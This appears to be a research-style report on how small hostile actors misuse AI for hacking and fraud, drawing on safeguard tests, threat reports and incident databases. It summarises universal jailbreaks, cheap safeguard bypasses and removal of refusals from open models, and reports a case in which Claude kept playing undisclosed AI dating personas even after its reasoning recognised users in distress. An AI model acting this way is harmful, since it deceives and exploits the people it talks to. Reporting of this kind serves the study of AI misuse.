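Staffing is a bigger obstacle to large trials than money. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year. METR puts its cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another leading set of biology questions. METR's author proposes running large trials about every six months, which would show whether the quick tests that developers run on each new model are still informative. Adding another model to an existing trial costs relatively little once the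 participants are in place.

A cheaper design compares two generations of AI directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a piece of AI research software run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The task had nothing to do with misuse, and METR describes the study as a pilot. But this kind of trial measures how much a new model adds over an older one, and the size of the difference is a reason to be wary of applying any result from 2025 to the models of late 2026.

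The six-monthly schedule depends on being able to reverse a release at least partly, an assumption that METR's author states explicitly. If a trial shows that a model on a company's own servers helps novices more than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards the same week. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so the trial would have to happen before release.

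## How hostile actors reach AI models and what restricts them

A developer's options after a worrying test result depend on how people access its model. If the model is hosted, meaning it runs on computers controlled by the developer or a partner company, the developer can monitor, refuse or cut off any request. It loses that control over an open-weight model, which people can download and run themselves. Many hostile actors can choose between the two, so they may respond to strict rules on one model by switching to another.

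### The access routes

The simplest route is to use an ordinary account and hide its purpose. The hostile actor pays the standard subscription and either lies about the project or never mentions it. This is cheap, but the developer then has payment details and a conversation history that it can give to the police.

Stolen credentials make it harder to trace an account's activity to the person responsible. A company that builds a model into its own software uses an API key, a long password that lets the model's developer identify the company and bill it for the software's requests. A thief who uses the key looks to the developer like the paying customer. The developer may notice a change in the customer's behaviour, but the account is in the victim's name. Anthropic found that criminals had used one stolen key for about three weeks.

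Unauthorised resellers sell model access to people the developer never deals with. Many of these customers probably only want a lower price or a service that isn't available in their country. But all their requests arrive under the reseller's accounts, so the developer has trouble telling one customer's project from another's. If the developer bans the reseller, the customers can go elsewhere, and the developer may never learn who they were.

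A person who downloads an open-weight model needs no account with the developer. The main practical limit is computing power. The largest open models are far too big for a home computer, so a small group would usually have to rent machines or pay a company that hosts the model. That company could monitor its customers, but the model's developer cannot make sure it does.

Analysts usually judge that small groups could not steal a closed model's weights, because leading developers guard their weights much more closely than most companies guard their data. The most likely exception is a disgruntled employee, whom RAND's scale of attackers puts in the third tier alongside criminal syndicates. RAND drew up that scale in 2024, before any AI model could take over a simulated company network, so the usual judgement may need revising. A small group could also use weights that someone else had stolen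 and published.

### What each safeguard can see

Developers of hosted models combine several safeguards, which work from different information.

| Safeguard | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The conversation so far | Decline to help |
| Filters | Requests and answers, checked separately from the model | Block an exchange |
| Account checks | The customer's identity, payment details or employer | Limit who can use which abilities |
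| Monitoring | Activity over time and across accounts | Alert investigators |
| Bans | The evidence that investigators have gathered | Close accounts |

A model has little to go on except what the user writes when deciding whether to refuse. A consultant testing a client's network and a criminal attacking it can ask the same question in the same words. Filters are usually separate AI systems trained to recognise a few prohibited subjects. They don't solve this problem, but they may still block the answer if a user persuades the model to help.

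Account checks can distinguish a consultant from a stranger, but they don't show what either will do with the model's help. Monitoring can reveal patterns across messages, but often only after the model has answered. This delay matters less for hacking than for biology. An investigator who spots an intrusion on its third day can close the account before the attackers finish, but can't take back dangerous biological information the model has already provided. Developers therefore have more reason to rely on immediate filters in biology.

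A banned attacker may simply move to another account or another company. Anthropic also shares what it learns with authorities and other companies, which can help them recognise the same attacker.

Zhang compares combined safeguards to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, in which each slice covers holes in the others. Suppose three layers each let through 10% of harmful attempts. One attempt in 1,000 gets past all three if the layers fail independently, but one in ten does if the same attempts get past every layer. Developers can only find out where their own system falls between these extremes by testing all the layers together.

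### How long safeguards hold against experts

AISI's specialists pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards that work for many different harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares biological misuse tests of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert jailbroke the first in ten minutes by exploiting a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required an entirely new attack.

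By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. With their safeguards bypassed, the systems answered prohibited questions almost as accurately as comparable models with no safeguards.

Seven hours was enough for a specialist working with the companies' cooperation. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer, and a criminal also risks losing the account during the attempt. Small groups without such a specialist could still benefit if somebody else published a working method, but on a hosted model the developer can then repair the weakness for every user at once.

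The 40-fold figure comes from only two systems, in one of the fields that developers defend best. AISI often found it much easier to get harmful help in other fields, and basic, widely available methods still worked on some recent systems. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI concluded that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences.

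Results from 2026 are also mixed. In February AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of expert labour may become a less useful measure. In May The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's team had recently obtained hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. That figure isn't directly comparable with the seven hours for biology, but it may still be a sign of progress, since safeguards outside biology had often failed much faster.

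FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four leading models under identical conditions to find the price of reliably obtaining help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but those of the other two models each failed for less than $300, well within the $1,000 budget that RAND assumes for its lowest tier of attacker.

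A model that withstood this test may still be insecure, because another team might succeed where FAR.AI failed. The contrast between the models is more informative than any single model's result. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use, so companies with weaker defences could improve a great deal without waiting for new research.

### The cost to legitimate users

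Stricter filters block more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Because hostile users are rare, even an accurate filter can flag far more harmless requests than harmful ones.

If 100 out of ten million conversations about biology involved someone planning harm, a filter that caught 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly stopped 0.5% of the others would block 95 harmful conversations and about 50,000 harmless ones. Many of the harmless ones would probably come from people whose work protects others, such as vaccine researchers, because their questions look most like an attacker's.

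AISI notes that some kinds of misuse are easier to block because the same requests have few harmless purposes. This helps explain why developers have made more progress with narrow biological filters than with blocking hacking requests, since defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers. Half of the AI users in RAND's hacking trial had requests refused, and a professional security tester would have had reason to ask many of the same questions.

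Vetting customers lets a developer give trusted people more help than it offers everyone else. It also takes time and favours people with an employer who can vouch for them. An independent researcher or student doing useful work may have trouble proving it.

### Restricted release

Anthropic took this approach furthest with Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it limited the model to trusted cyber defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, to give them a head start before attackers had models of similar ability. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that participants had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

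The head start was short. Fasano and colleagues wrote at the end of September, five months after the announcement, that such models had arrived. Once a flaw is found, somebody also has to write a fix and every affected organisation has to install it. The number of those flaws fixed by September would be a better measure of the programme's success.

Governments have also influenced who gets access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that after a US government review, Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. AISI could still test that model, but could not test its successor, Mythos 5.1, before release. Restrictions can therefore exclude foreign companies that need to defend themselves, and even a government body that tests models for weaknesses.

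A developer can also delay training a new model. In November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had disclosed a delay in the company's training. Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also proposes laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, as well as evaluators who work inside the companies. A training delay postpones a model's abilities for everyone, including the chosen defenders who would get to use them first under a restricted release.

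Amodei argues in the same essay that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and testing. But if rivals release equally capable models with weaker safeguards, hostile actors can use those instead.

Some evidence suggests that restrictions and strong safeguards keep attackers out. All but one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's September report involved its less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The exception was a case of illicit distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. But attackers may also have found the older models good enough, or used the newer ones without Anthropic noticing. We can't tell from the report which explanation is right, because it covers only the misuse Anthropic detected.

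### How far behind open models are

Restricting a closed model delays misuse until an open-weight model can do the same things. Researchers estimate the length of this delay by finding the earliest closed model that matched a given open one and counting the days between their releases.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open and closed models with an index of general ability. The Chinese open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and Claude Fable 5.1 was the first publicly available closed model to reach that level. Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

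Open models seem to lag further behind closed ones in hacking. Barry's October comparison for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July AISI had put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

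| Source | Open-weight model | Abilities compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | Overall | 177 days |

Barry made the October estimate before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were available, but they probably don't change it much for hacking. AISI found the model comparable to Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June, and concluded that the gap had stayed about the same. An open model can be three months behind in general but five months behind in hacking.

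Raschka's figures exclude models that developers keep private or restrict, so defenders with special access may have a longer head start than 93 days. The lag is also an average over many abilities. A hostile actor needs only the few that matter for one project, and an open model may already have those.

Open models may be catching up partly because they are trained on the outputs of closed ones. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the security company Graphistry had suggested GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the suggestion remains unproven. If it is right, better control over accounts on closed models would also slow the spread of their abilities to open ones.

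### Why nobody can undo an open release

A developer that publishes weights gives up most of the safeguards in the earlier table. It can no longer monitor use, ban a user or fix a newly discovered weakness in every copy. People can share the model and run it on private systems, and deleting the download page doesn't affect existing copies. Copies keep the model's trained refusals, but AISI reports that users can remove them cheaply. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's own hacking tests of open models.

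Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 shows the limits of a careful release. The company delayed publishing the weights for safety reasons. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) cites a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, who said no Chinese developer was previously known to have publicly justified a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. But whoever runs the model controls the screening and monitoring, so someone with a private copy can leave them out.

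When Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3, simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has a commercial interest in this comparison, but its finding is consistent with AISI's experience of other open models. CAISI separately rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

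A more promising safeguard is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In October AISI tested this on open-weight protein models, which are specialised biology tools. It found the filtering effective and selective, but the effect may not last if someone trains the model further. Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking, because attacking software takes many of the same skills as writing it.

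Access checks on specialised biology tools will offer much less protection if AI coding agents can reliably recreate those tools from limited published information. AISI also tested whether agents could do this.

### The case for openness and the case for restraint

Open models have advantages for people who defend against attacks. Defenders can run them privately on their own hardware, and no developer can withdraw or alter a model that a hospital, for example, depends on. Researchers can study the weights directly, as AISI's safety team does. Open models can also be cheaper to use. In AISI's tests, one attempt at The Last Ones, a simulated company network, cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with comparable Claude models.

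Security professionals already find open models useful. Graphistry told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it would recommend for cybersecurity work of roughly frontier quality. Organisations that cannot get into a restricted-release programme like Glasswing may have no better alternative. But open models' low price and lack of supervision are just as useful to criminals.

The other main argument for openness is that releasing a model's weights adds little marginal risk. OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting before releasing it in August 2025. Zhang notes that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, but that other open models performed comparably. Withholding it would therefore have made little difference to anyone who could download one of those models. FAR.AI's results support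 a similar argument, because an attacker who can get past a closed model's safeguards for $300 gains less from an open one.

This reasoning has a flaw because open releases are permanent. Suppose a developer publishes weights when two hosted models have weak safeguards, and correctly concludes that it is adding little risk. If the two companies fix their safeguards a month later, the open model becomes the easiest way to get the same help, so its marginal risk rises even though the model hasn't changed. Developers who rely on this argument should therefore also ask whether the alternatives are likely to stay available.

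Zhang doubts that openness will help defenders more than attackers, because an attacker needs only one way in, while defenders have to guard against all of them and are slower to trust unreliable AI tools with important systems. Early surveys suggest that many experts expect attackers to have the advantage, at least in the short term. But Zhang's argument leaves out that defenders can protect millions of users by repairing a single flaw in widely used software, including users who have never heard of the flaw.

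Much depends on how quickly those repairs reach people. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits the cyber risks of open models after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October. He thinks the cyber risks of AI began to materialise that month, and he expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. He also thinks the strain on security teams suggests the system is working, because more people and money are going into repairs.

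For hacking, the case for delaying an open release is stronger than the case for preventing it. AISI argues that good protection on the leading models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders prepare for a capability before attackers can easily use it. It doesn't expect the protection to last indefinitely, because the cost of building a model with a given ability keeps falling. Even a few months can be valuable if people use them to repair software.

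The same few months help defenders less in biology. Defenses against a disease can't be sent out like a software update, and better vaccines, detection and hospital capacity usually take years to build. An open model that gave real help with a biological weapon would leave defenders much less time to prepare than they need, so the argument for withholding its weights, or for keeping the dangerous knowledge out of them, is much stronger.

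## Recorded misuse in cyberattacks

Most of the evidence that hackers misuse AI consists of cases that companies chose to publish. These cases can establish that somebody carried out a particular attack with AI, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often this happens.

### Where the records come from

AI developers can see an attacker's requests and what their model does in response, but not what the attacker does by hand or with another company's model. Anthropic also leaves most victims unnamed in its threat report, so outsiders have trouble checking the damage.

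Security firms often begin investigating when a victim calls them in after a break-in. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combined findings from Google's Gemini models with evidence from Mandiant, the company's incident-response business, and separate research. Investigators who arrive after an attack may have to infer AI use from the style of the code left behind, and a hacker who tidies up may leave no sign of it.

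Attackers sometimes expose their own records by mistake. The security company SOCRadar found 8,257 AI messages on seven exposed servers (Ahmed, 2026, *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*). It linked the servers to ransomware affiliates, criminals who extort victims with software that another group supplies. Such messages are strong evidence that the criminals used AI, but the number of messages doesn't measure how much AI helped them.

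Police and governments, unlike companies, can seize a suspect's computer, but they tend to publish later and in less detail. The public AI Incident Database lists a July 2026 attack in which hackers took more than 2,564 personnel records from Taiwanese government systems. Taiwan later confirmed that an AI-assisted campaign from overseas had targeted its agencies, but it did not name the attackers. They had suspected links to China, so this was probably not the work of a small group.

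Databases like this one make cases easier to find, but they can be several steps removed from the evidence. MIT cautions that its incident tracker consists of a language model's classifications of entries in the AI Incident Database, which relies on submissions. The OECD's incident monitor also includes AI-generated summaries.

### Three cases from Anthropic

A French-speaking hacker attacked European political organisations in the spring of 2026, working alone and paying nothing for AI. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacker broke into at least 14. The stolen data included details of party donors, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and applications from students, some of them minors. The hacker took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions.

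Claude helped the hacker find weaknesses, write software and sort the stolen data. The hacker then built a search engine on the dark web where anyone could look up people affiliated with the targeted political movement. It combined the new data with tens of millions of rows from older leaks, including national health identifiers. The people listed may suffer the most lasting harm, since nobody can make leaked data private again.

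The second case involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identifiers and millions of payment card records. They also gained access to an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

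AI made some of these thefts fast. In one operation, the attackers collected login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, and Anthropic found that AI agents did nearly all the work. In another, they went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Some of the reported damage is less certain. For example, the only evidence that the attackers could control electric-car chargers in customers' homes is their own claim.

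In the third case, a group of Chinese-speaking operators targeted about 50 organisations. They took student data from an education company and citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. They also used Claude to search for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment, and the searches continued while they were away from their computers. One search found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

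CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes this operation to two Chinese undergraduates. Anthropic said only that the students were two of the operators and did not say how many others there were. Anthropic also calls the operation espionage, and some of the material the group collected matched a state's intelligence priorities. The group may have had a government sponsor or customer, in which case it wouldn't count as a small hostile actor.

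### Whether attackers still need skill

Several of these people already had considerable skill, so Anthropic's conclusion from its cases that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" is too strong. ShinyHunters was known for large data thefts, and Anthropic describes the suspected affiliates as "advanced threat actors". One of the two undergraduates had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. OpenAI's definition of a novice allows for a basic technical background, so it might cover a student like that, but few security professionals would call this person unsophisticated.

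The lone political hacker is the best evidence for Anthropic's claim, because one person did what would once have taken a team. But Anthropic says much more about what the hacker achieved than about what they already knew. Someone who can direct several AI agents and check one model's findings against another's is probably a capable programmer, although AI may have supplied some of that ability.

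AI seems to have replaced the attackers' labour more than their skill. Anthropic notes that the attacks were of familiar kinds and none depended on an entirely new technique. But they needed fewer people, because AI agents can do work in parallel that previously required extra staff. A competent hacker can now pursue dozens of organisations at once, including some that would not have been worth a team's time. This is a serious change even if AI helps unskilled people much less. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, reported a similar warning from Google in September.

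Attackers kept control of the decisions that mattered most to them, such as choosing targets and turning stolen data into money. Anthropic found that a person had directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so more automation doesn't always mean more harm.

Anthropic's choice of cases also favours its conclusion. A report on the most notable operations would probably leave out an amateur who spent a month using Claude and failed to break into any system. Researchers also need data on unsuccessful attempts to find out how much skill matters.

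### Attackers' own logs

Some of those attempts appear in a study by Talos, Cisco's threat-research group. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) examines logs of hackers' conversations with AI models, along with files from their machines. Talos could collect this material because the hackers had accidentally exposed it online (Axios, *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026).

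Biasini found that what AI could add depended largely on the hacker's existing skill. Novices could produce working malicious software, but it did little and they struggled to improve it. Advanced users built capabilities that he calls "astonishing". The table gives four cases involving hackers below the top skill level.

| Operator | Skill, as Talos judged it | What AI contributed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
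| French-speaking credential thief | Intermediate at running attacks; novice to intermediate at software | Turned public research into an automated system | Data from 54 systems, from a list of 9,180 |
| Turkish-speaking cryptocurrency miner | Intermediate at running operations; novice to intermediate at software | Looked after servers; no direct link to the mining software | Up to 582 machines mining at once |
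| Portuguese-speaking security tester | Junior to intermediate in security; less experienced at software | Wrote code, ran it and fixed errors | About 1.9 million password guesses without a successful login |
| Bulk-email operator | Intermediate to advanced with email; novice to intermediate at software | Built and ran most of the system | A working but unreliable system |

The credential thief got data from only about 0.6% of the systems on the list, but 54 victims is a large number for one person of moderate ability. Low success rates matter less with automation because each extra attempt takes so little effort.

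AI also created work for these people. The bulk-email operator had little interest in reading the code, and the model spent much of the conversation fixing problems caused by its own earlier changes. Someone with more experience might have spotted the mistakes sooner. RAND's hacking trial is consistent with this, since AI mainly helped its novices get started.

Safeguards did little to stop the hackers Talos studied. Models sometimes refused, but Biasini found that most users got the help they wanted without sophisticated methods. In one case, a hacker was refused by one model, switched to an open model without safeguards, and then copied a database with more than 1,300 users. This single case doesn't show how many other people gave up after a refusal.

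The logs probably over-represent careless hackers, because Talos could only study people who had left their files exposed. But careless hackers aren't necessarily incompetent. Anthropic found that one prolific ShinyHunters suspect had also exposed parts of his operation. Some people in the logs may not have been criminals. The Portuguese-speaking tester seems to have done some legitimate consulting, and Talos could not always tell authorised security work from an attack.

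Biasini calls the collection "significant" but does not give its size, so readers can't work out what proportion of the hackers succeeded. The study is still better evidence about skill than Anthropic's report, because it covers people of very different abilities and records their failures.

### From assisted to unattended attacks

In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report concluded that autonomous attacks "remain limited". According to TechInformed, the report states that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported." Models tended to lose track of long operations, issue irrelevant commands and fail to recover from simple mistakes. The report also noted at least one real attack that was partly autonomous, according to Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world’s biggest AI risk review*.

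The best-known attack of this kind had come to light in November 2025. According to the AI Incident Database, a suspected Chinese state-linked group used Claude to automate 80–90% of its intrusions against roughly 30 targets. Tests at the time also supported the report's caution, since no model finished AISI's simulated company network until April 2026.

Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, took little comfort from the lack of full autonomy. He told TechInformed that attackers were already using AI to find and exploit flaws, which let them carry out more attacks with less expertise. Anthropic's later cases support his point about the number of attacks one person can run, but the evidence on expertise in Talos's logs is more mixed.

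The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described AI as making attackers more productive at tasks such as research and writing malicious software. By May, Google had stopped a criminal group that had used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. OECD's *Google Thwarts First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Attempt* (2026) describes this as the first known case of its kind and says the group had planned to use the flaw against many victims.

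In October, IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker had allegedly used AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites for about $50 each. One hundred attacks at that price would cost $5,000, half the budget RAND allows an individual professional hacker, although failed attempts could raise the total. The figures are allegations, but the price is plausible because AISI's cheapest successful run against a much harder simulated network also cost about $50.

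In November Google announced what it believes was the first cyberattack that AI ran without a person at any stage. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the system looked for flaws, worked out how to exploit them and carried out the intrusion. The victims appear to have been French media, entertainment and education websites.

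Google knows much less about who was responsible. It based its description of the hackers on Russian-language comments in their code, and named no group or government. They could be a small criminal crew, a state agency or a contractor, so although this case shows what AI can do, we can't tell from it what a small group could do with AI.

Whether the attack was the first depends on the definition. In August Biasini had already described a system that ran whole intrusions unattended, with a series of successes mainly in Southeast Asia. Google's claim also covers the search for new flaws, which may explain why Google called this attack the first. The Safety Report accurately described what had been reported by February, but was out of date within the year.

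Google has a commercial reason to emphasise the change, since its announcement, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), also promotes a Google security product. The finding is still worth taking seriously because the company has unusually good access to evidence, but the headline calls for more caution than the details. One detail is that unattended attacks are often noisy and leave many traces. After the makers of one common programming language repaired two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them.

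### Counting the reports

The most useful public count comes from *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a database of published reports since January 2023. Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI, built it over a few weeks and launched it in November 2026. He admits in his announcement, *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026), that the database omits some cases and contains errors in others.

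By 17 November, it contained 289 reported attacks. The label "AI did attack work" applies to attacks that AI carried out alone or semi-autonomously, rather than only assisting a person.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The database lists 146 of the 289 reports as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. In a confirmed case, the AI developer, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attackers used AI and has evidence such as recovered conversations. In a strong case, a credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces such as the style of the code. A suspected case rests on thin evidence, such as one secondary source or the attacker's boast.

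These grades rate the evidence that AI played a part, not the damage. A confirmed case may rest on one company's account. Of the 289 reports, 57 have two or more independent publishers, 201 have one, and 31 are known only through another incident database.

The counts extend well beyond small groups and hacking in the narrow sense, and include fraud with cloned voices and faked video calls. Five of the 27 reports from 2024 date from February and describe state-linked groups that used ChatGPT, so a single round of disclosures can noticeably change an annual total. Two reports from early 2025, both classed as suspected, describe teenagers who allegedly used AI to make programs for attacks on Japanese companies.

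More reporting could explain some of the growth. Security firms now look for AI, journalists want stories about it, and someone building a database in late 2026 will find recent reports more easily than old ones. But these changes should increase reports of every kind. Reports in which AI only assisted a person rose by just under half, from 67 in 2025 to 98 in 2026, while those in which AI did attack work rose sixfold. Firms and journalists may be especially interested in autonomous attacks, but the shift is large and fits the improvement in models well, so at least part of it is probably real.

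### Rates and comparisons

Even a complete collection of published reports would not show how common AI-assisted attacks are. If hackers carried out 1,000 of them each year, and investigators noticed and published 1% in the first year and 3% in the second, the number of reports would rise from 10 to 30 although the number of attacks stayed the same. The 45% figure for 2026 is a share of published reports about AI-assisted attacks. The share of all cyberattacks could be much lower.

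Researchers would need to know how many attacks occurred in total, including those that failed and those that didn't use AI. Companies that respond to break-ins come closest to having this count, because they investigate whatever their clients report. A firm like Mandiant could publish how many of its cases in a year involved AI and how the losses compared with those in its other cases. Its clients would still not represent all victims, because small businesses and individuals rarely hire such firms.

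The label "AI-assisted" is also becoming less informative. Programmers now use AI for much of their ordinary work, and criminals who write software probably do the same. If every hacker used AI to correct a few lines of code, all attacks would count as AI-assisted, but the harm might hardly change.

Harmful events can be counted without asking whether AI caused them. Otto reports that Google found 22 previously unknown software flaws under attack in August 2026, compared with a monthly rate of 11 earlier in the year and an average of eight a month in 2025. This count doesn't depend on recognising AI-written code, so the rise is more convincing than a rise in AI-related reports. But the figure of 22 comes from one exceptional month and includes attacks by states. Defenders also use AI, so they may have become better at noticing such attacks.

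A second problem is that a case file records only what happened with AI. When a crew using AI breaks into 30 companies in a year, AI made a huge difference if the crew would otherwise have broken into two, and a small one if it would have broken into 25. The ShinyHunters collective was already stealing data on a large scale, so some of the recent thefts would probably have happened without AI. Anthropic's investigators have enough experience to reasonably estimate the difference, but they have no record of the same crew attacking the same targets in the same months without AI.

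One case from July 2026 comes unusually close to such a comparison. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a hacker whose autonomous AI attacks failed because they could not get past login checks, but whose manual attacks succeeded and led to the theft of data. The summary is AI-generated and may be inaccurate, and the hacker may have used the two methods on targets of different difficulty.

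## Recorded misuse in fraud, weapons work, biology and physical attacks

Outside hacking, investigators have even fewer chances to compare what people do with and without AI. Police have begun to count fraud losses linked to AI. For weapons, biology and physical violence, the evidence is a small number of cases from company reports, court papers and police statements. Like the published hacking cases, these are too selective a sample for estimating rates, but they often show what skills, equipment and helpers people had besides AI.

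### A dating-app network

Anthropic found an app studio in China that used Claude to build and run more than 20 dating apps aimed at Americans. The studio advertised the apps as fully human, but about three in four of the profiles were AI personas. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who had to buy in-app coins once they used up their message quota.

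The personas generated about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or nearly 170,000 a day. If one person could write 1,000 messages a day, the studio would have needed about 170 people. In earlier experiments, AI had persuaded strangers to hand over money, and here a business used it on thousands of them at once.

The studio still had to recruit gig workers to make live video calls and follow users on social media, because suspicious users wanted proof that their matches were real. This need for people may not last. According to Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*, criminals can already buy kits for cloning a person's voice and appearance.

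Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the payments or the deception. In a few cases Claude's written reasoning identified the harm, including when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, but it continued the role.

Anthropic measured the network's reach in people and messages rather than money, so the financial damage is unclear. The studio also had employees and paid workers, which puts it at the upper end of what counts as a small hostile actor. But a lone fraudster may be able to rent similar help. In 2025 Anthropic found someone offering other scammers a bot that wrote dating messages.

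### Estimates of fraud losses

In April 2026 the FBI published its first figures for losses to AI-related scams, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 complaints about these scams, with losses of $893 million. They accounted for about 2% of the internet crime complaints the FBI received in 2025 and 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

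These figures depend on what victims mention. The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if it mentions artificial intelligence, whether or not anyone has established that the criminal used it. The total leaves out people who never reported the crime or didn't realise that AI had written to them. It could also include people who lost money in a fake AI company, even if the fraudster used no AI.

According to the FBI, AI-related complaints account for $632 million of the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud. It says the difference demonstrates that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. This is plausible, but the figures would look the same if most investment fraudsters didn't use AI.

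A rough comparison using the report's totals puts the average loss at about $40,000 per AI-related complaint, nearly twice the $20,700 average for all complaints. Part of the difference arises because investment fraud, which is unusually costly, makes up a larger share of the AI-related complaints. Average losses are higher for AI-related complaints in some types of fraud but not in others.

| Type of fraud | AI-related complaints | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all complaints |
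|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $145,000 | $119,000 |
| Business email compromise (tricking companies into making payments) | 135 | $224,000 | $123,000 |
| Technical support | 574 | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Romance | 626 | $30,000 | $40,000 |

INTERPOL (2026) gives a much more dramatic figure, that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods, but doesn't explain the calculation in its announcement. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis found the same ratio when it compared cryptocurrency scams. Scam operations that had bought AI tools with cryptocurrency took in an estimated $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for the others, according to Investment Executive. INTERPOL may have used this comparison, but that is only a guess.

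According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*, the Chainalysis figures measure revenue, so they don't show how much profit the scammers made. Large operations may also be more likely to buy AI tools, in which case they would have earned more anyway. But some scammers in the comparison group probably used ordinary chatbots that they got for free or paid for by card, which would make AI's effect look smaller than it is.

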